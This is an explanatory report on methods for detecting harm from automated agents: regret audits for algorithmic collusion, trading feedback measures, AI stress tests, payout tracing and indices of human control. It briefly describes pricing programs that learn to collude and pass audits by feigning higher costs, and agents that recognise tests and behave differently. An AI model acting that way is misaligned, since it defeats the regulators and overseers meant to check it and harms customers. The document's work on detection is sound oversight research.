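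Similar pressure may affect the use of AI. ECONtribute's *AI for homework* describes an experiment with about 2,000 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and Britain. For every ten-point rise in the percentage share of other teenagers using AI for schoolwork, parents would pay $1.83 more for a three-month subscription. Fear of falling behind could explain this, but parents might also take other families' use as a sign that the tool works. Some parents supported a ban on AI but let their own children use it. According to Chicago Booth's *Parents trapped between circuits*, 20% of these parents said they feared their children might fall behind, while more than 70% of parents thought AI would help in the short run.

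A regulator who put the same questions only to companies could draw the wrong conclusion. Two bakers who compete on price would each pay for both to stop competing, because they would earn more as a cartel. They would give the same answers as the firms with bidding systems. The regulator would also have to ask customers, who lose from a cartel but might lose nothing if wasteful bidding stopped.

### Auditing the prices a program chose

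A regulator can also examine a pricing program's decisions without asking anyone's opinion. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a test based on regret, the extra profit a seller could have made by charging different prices while its rivals' prices stayed the same.

In the market that Calvano used to test pricing programs, a seller that charges the monopoly price when its rival does too earns 33.7 a round. It could have earned 41.2 by undercutting, so its regret, the profit it gave up, is 7.5. When both charge the competitive price, regret is zero. A seller that keeps passing up 7.5 a round is either making a mistake or holding back to avoid a price war.

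The audit estimates regret from the seller's own records:

1. In every round, the pricing program records the probability it gave to each possible price, the price it drew and the quantity it sold.
2. The auditor estimates how much each price would have sold. If the program had a 10% chance of charging £5, did so and sold 4 units, the auditor counts 40 units for £5 in that round. The auditor counts none in rounds when the program charged something else. The average comes out right because the program charges £5 only one time in ten.
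3. For every price the program used, the auditor finds the replacement that would have earned the most, then averages the gains over all rounds.
4. Because the auditor doesn't know the seller's costs, this calculation covers the whole range of plausible costs and keeps the lowest regret.
5. The auditor adds a margin of error, which is larger if the program rarely tried some prices. The seller passes if the total is no more than twice the target the regulator has set.

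An audit that tests replacements for each price separately lets sellers use information that the auditor lacks. A hotel that charges more on weekdays because demand is higher will pass if both its weekday and weekend prices suit the demand. An audit that compared a seller's record only with the best single price would be too lenient. Hartline and colleagues give the example of a seller that charges 0.30 to buyers it recognises as having little to spend, and 0.66 to everyone else to match its rival. No single price would have earned it more, but lowering 0.66 to 0.60 and keeping the 0.30 price would have.

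A seller can fail the audit through incompetence. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, consider this acceptable because good pricing programs are readily available. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) treats it as an advantage that the audit can identify both bad programs and programs that have learned to retaliate.

The audit can therefore help find prices that are too high even for the sellers. In the earlier example of a product that costs nothing to make, each of two sellers charging 8 could have earned 25 instead of 8 by cutting its price, a regret of 17. To tell this shared loss from profitable collusion, the auditor would have to check whether the sellers would also earn more if they all cut their prices together.

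Low regret doesn't show that people are well served. The two firms with bidding systems have no regret, because buying was the best choice for each whatever the other did. Drivers who take the link in Braess's network also have no regret. The audit detects agents that fail to pursue their own advantage, so it will miss any trap in which pursuing that advantage causes the harm.

Sellers may also pass an audit by appearing to have higher costs than they do. In Calvano's market, the true cost is 1 per unit and the monopoly price is 1.92, which would be the competitive price if the cost were about 1.53. An auditor who considered that cost plausible would pass two sellers charging the monopoly price. Hartline and colleagues found that colluding Q-learning programs could pass this way, and they recommend that regulators investigate which costs are reasonable for the industry.

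The audit can also require too much data to be practical. Suppose a seller can sell at most one unit a round and chooses among five prices, using each at least 2% of the time. By the formula in the 2024 paper, the auditor would need about 90 million rounds for 95% confidence and a margin of error of a tenth of the highest price. A shop that changed its price every minute would take about 170 years to produce that many. The formula guarantees accuracy in the worst case, so less data may often be enough, but the audit is still better suited to fast online markets. The 2025 version no longer requires sellers to try every price, but it assumes the worst about prices they haven't tried.

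Sellers or bidders can also coordinate in ways that their individual records don't show. Suppose two bidders in an auction each bid £10 half the time and £6 half the time, and the seller receives the higher bid. If they choose independently, at least one bids £10 in three auctions out of four, and the seller gets £9 on average. If they always bid high or low together, the average falls to £8. An auditor who looked at either bidder alone would see the same mix of bids in both cases.

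*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) proves that tests of one participant's price level can't detect this kind of collusion any better than chance. It also argues that a regret audit lenient enough to pass an honest but imperfect market would pass the colluders too. To detect the collusion, a regulator would have to examine the participants' bids together. From real auction data, the paper estimates that a coalition of five could take 4.6% to 10.6% of sellers' revenue, depending on how the data are cleaned.

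How much a regulator can examine depends on the law. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) describes levels of access ranging from part of the price history to the pricing programs' full code and training data. More access makes collusion easier to detect but exposes more of a company's business secrets. The paper explores a compromise in which the regulator sees how the programs respond to each other's prices, but has no information about demand or training. Even the paper's small example, with two sellers and three possible prices, has 101 possible equilibria.

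### Measuring how far trades trigger other trades

Researchers can also use records from many participants to tell whether a market is prone to runaway selling. They can fit a Hawkes process, a model in which each event makes others more likely, to the exact times of trades or price changes. They estimate the model's loop gain by finding the mix of outside and triggered events that best explains how the events cluster. If the gain is 0.7, 100 outside events lead to about 333 events in total, so 70% of all events are reactions to others.

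In 2012 Vladimir Filimonov and Didier Sornette applied this method to E-mini futures, the contracts at the centre of the Flash Crash. They estimated that the share of price changes triggered by earlier ones rose from about 30% in 1998 to more than 70% from 2007. The increase seemed to show that automation had brought the market closer to the threshold of 1. A year later, Stephen Hardiman and two colleagues allowed for reactions that take much longer to fade, and found a gain close to 1 throughout the period, with no clear rise.

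The disagreement shows that the method can easily raise a false alarm. Trading is busier when a market opens and after important news. If a model is built on a steady rate of outside events, it will count these bursts as reactions to earlier trading. A high estimate also doesn't show who is losing money. The estimate is more useful as a warning when it rises sharply and the rise also appears under different assumptions.

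Regulators might also want to know whether many people's agents tend to buy and sell together. No single firm has all the trades, and firms can't freely share their clients' data. Kohli proposes a way to measure the correlation from totals:

1. Each platform scales every client's daily trades so that buying and selling average out to zero and a typical trade has a size of 1.
2. It limits unusually large values and adds up the results for all its clients.
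3. The platforms combine their totals with a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum for the whole market. They also add a little random noise, so that nobody can work out one client's trades.
4. The regulator squares the daily sum, averages it over many days and corrects for the noise. The effective number of independent investors is N² divided by this average, where N is the number of clients.

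If 1,000 clients each buy or sell one share at a time, the effective number of independent investors is 1 million divided by the average square of their net trade. When the clients trade independently, most trades cancel and the average square is about 1,000, which gives about 1,000 independent investors. When they all trade identically, the average square is 1 million and the market effectively has one investor. An average square of 500,000 would mean that the clients behave like two independent investors.

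In Kohli's simulations, protecting privacy reduced accuracy very little. The typical error was 0.2% with 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting. Noise caused more trouble when the regulator used the total each day to decide whether to limit trading. With 100,000 clients, noise triggered the limit on an extra 23% of days, but with 1 million clients the false alarms disappeared.

A high correlation between agents' trades is a poor predictor of market-wide falls, though. Kohli took measurements from the first half of 240 simulated markets and used them to forecast the worst agent-driven falls in the second half. In markets held back for testing, the correlation explained only 1% of the variation in those falls. An index that combined the size of the agents' total trades, the market's volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56%. Its forecasts were still off by an average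 of 0.39 percentage points, when the median fall was 0.87 points. Nobody has tested the index on real agents' trades.

Joint stress tests can show how participants would react to a shock that hasn't happened. In an exercise that ended in 2024, the Bank of England gave about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms the same imaginary crisis and asked each what it would do. The Bank compared the answers and found that some funds were counting on loans that banks did not intend to make, which no firm could have discovered from its own plans.

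A regulator could run the actual AI agents in a copy of the market instead of asking managers to predict how they would behave. If five agents each sold £1 billion when tested alone but sold £8 billion in total when tested together, the extra £3 billion would come from their reactions to one another. The test could exaggerate the danger if the copy left out investors who would buy at low prices, or miss it if the agents recognised the test and behaved differently. In January 2026 a committee of British MPs called on regulators to run stress tests designed for AI.

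### Whether capital pays out more than it absorbs

Tests of single markets can't show whether a whole economy is investing too much for people's benefit. The economists Andrew Abel, Gregory Mankiw, Lawrence Summers and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a test for this in 1989. It compares what capital earns with what the economy puts back into it:

net payout = income from capital − investment

The economy is dynamically efficient if the net payout is a positive share of capital's value at all times and in all circumstances, and inefficient if that share is always negative. If the sign changes, the test is inconclusive.

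In the earlier Solow example, capital receives a third of output. When people save 20% of their income, capital earns about 26 a year and investment uses 15 of that, leaving 11 to pay out. When they save 60%, capital earns about 45 but investment uses 80. People then have to put in 35 a year from their wages to maintain and expand the capital, and as a group they never get it back.

The test needs only national accounts. It avoids having to choose the right interest rate to compare with growth, which is difficult because safe bonds and risky shares earn very different returns. Abel and his colleagues found that, in every year from 1929 to 1985, American capital earned more than was invested in it. Six other rich countries also passed the test for 1960 to 1984.

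François Geerolf reassessed these results in work first circulated in 2013. He had better data on self-employment income and land rent, which are easy to mistake for returns on capital. A self-employed plumber's earnings are partly pay for work, and land rent isn't a return on investment because nobody built the land. After he corrected for both, no advanced economy met the condition for efficiency, and Japan and South Korea had clearly invested too much. The corrected data didn't settle whether most of the others, including the United States, were wasting capital.

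An investment boom can cause a false alarm. The technology companies that put nearly all their operating cash into investment in 2026 paid out almost nothing, but railways and power stations also absorbed money for years before they paid it back. The test applies to the whole economy over long periods, so one industry's results in a single year prove little.

Even if capital clearly pays out more than it absorbs, and so passes the test, people may not receive the money. Suppose machines earn 300 a year and absorb 200 in new investment. The remaining 100 goes to an ownerless fund, which spends it on electricity for calculations that nobody uses, so no person gains.

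Someone would therefore have to follow the payments to their final recipients. Suppose company A pays 40% of its dividends to people and 60% to fund B. The fund passes 40% of what it receives to people, returns 40% to A and spends the rest on its own servers. If a and b are the shares of each one's payments that eventually reach people, then

a = 0.4 + 0.6b and b = 0.4 + 0.4a

which gives a = 0.84. So 84% of A's dividends eventually reach people, compared with the 40% that a look at its direct shareholders would suggest. If A and B paid only each other, nothing would reach anyone, however large the dividends.

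This calculation can raise false alarms too. Amazon went decades without paying a dividend, but its shareholders could sell their shares at a profit and spend the money. An investigator would have to check both what people received in a given year and whether they could still sell their shares or force a payout.

### Indices of human influence

People could also lose control while their living standards rise. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, expects cheaper goods and services to make the early stages look very good for the average person. In an interview that Wilbin summarises, Duvenaud compares people's possible future to that of a monarch who once owned everything and became a figurehead. People relying on a measure of consumption might not detect the loss of control until they had little power left to respond.

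Wilbin's summary lists several emerging projects, including a Gradual Disempowerment Index meant to define and track how much agency people are losing over time. Duvenaud describes research in this area as at the "beta" stage, so the index is better seen as a proposal than as a working warning system.

Some existing measures could help detect such outcomes. National accounts record labour's share of income and household consumption, and political scientists rate how far governments answer to their citizens. Each covers only part of the problem. A falling labour share could mean that workers have lost bargaining power, or that more people live comfortably from investments. Household consumption could stay high because a government chose to pay for it, even if citizens had no way to make the government do so.

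Combining such figures requires a judgement about how much each one matters. Suppose people legally own 90% of companies but make only 10% of their important decisions. An index that weighted the two equally would give a score of 50. If ownership counted for 80% of the index, the score would be 74. Neither weighting is obviously right, and a change in the score might reflect the choice of weights more than a change in human control.

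Counting the decisions people make themselves could also raise a false alarm when they delegate willingly. A pensioner who lets an agent manage her savings has not lost control if she can stop it at any time. Testing whether people can still get their way would be more informative. Auditors could ask a sample of shareholders to demand a payout, or ask boards to reverse an automated decision, and record how often the company complied and how long it took. A rising failure rate would be a stronger warning than a fall in the number of human decisions. Companies might comply only during the tests, so auditors would also need records of ordinary requests.

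### Choosing a test for each case

No single test covers all the ways in which an automated system could fail people:

| Test | Overloaded grid | Speed race | Trading run | Production web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Compare peak demand with and without staggered charging | Compare investors' costs with and without batch auctions | Replay the same shock without the agents | Hard once people depend on the companies |
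| Collective valuation | Ask households about a shared charging schedule | Ask both traders and investors about ending the race | Weak, because few people can foresee a run | Most useful early on |
| Regret audit | Misses chargers that all follow the cheapest price | Misses a race in which speed pays for each firm | Finds mistaken selling but not a rational panic | Misses harm from companies that each pursue their own interest |
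| Correlation, self-excitation and stress tests | Show which equipment switches together | Show who reacts to the same news, but not the cost | Best suited to this case | Show close links, but not who benefits |
| Net payout and final recipients | Not suitable | Too broad for one market | Not suitable | Shows whether people still receive the proceeds |
| Index of human influence | Not suitable | Not suitable | Not suitable | Designed for this case, but not ready |

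The production web is the hardest case to detect because its early stages would pass many of these tests. Customers would pay low prices, companies would respond sensibly to competition, and dividends might still reach people. Regulators would have to track who receives the money and whether owners can still overrule the companies.

### Records of which agent acted for whom

Most of these tests depend on knowing which agent took an action and which person or company it served. Financial regulators already have some of this information. Since 2018, EU rules have required trading firms to report which client an order was for and which algorithm made the decision. The reports don't show whether two algorithms rely on the same AI model, so regulators could miss a monoculture.

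In most other markets, an agent that uses its owner's account looks like a person. When 20 car chargers start at midnight, an electricity company can't tell whether 20 households chose that time or one manufacturer set it as the default. The difference matters because a manufacturer could solve the problem with a single software update.

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI agents carry identifiers and that operators log their agents' actions. A registry could connect each identifier to the agent's operator, its principal and the model it uses. A record of the agent's instructions would also help investigators tell whether the agent made a mistake or was given the wrong target. But the registry could expose people's private purchases and companies' strategies, and dishonest operators might leave their agents unregistered. Totals like those in Kohli's scheme would be enough for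 some tests, and the full records could stay with the operators unless an investigator had good reason to ask for them.

Different bodies are in a position to collect the missing data:

- Exchanges and financial regulators could add the underlying model to their existing reports on algorithms.
- Grid operators could require data centres and makers of chargers to disclose their automatic settings before connecting.
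- Payment companies could mark purchases made by agents and record who authorised them.
- AI providers could report how many agents in each industry use the same model, without naming their customers.
- Tax authorities and statistical offices could trace dividends, rent and interest to the people who finally receive them.

Ownership may be the hardest to trace, because companies can hold one another's shares across many countries. Britain has required most companies to name the people who control them since 2016. The United States planned a similar register but exempted American companies from it in March 2025. Without such records, an investigator could see that an automated company was making money but might not be able to tell whether any person was receiving it.
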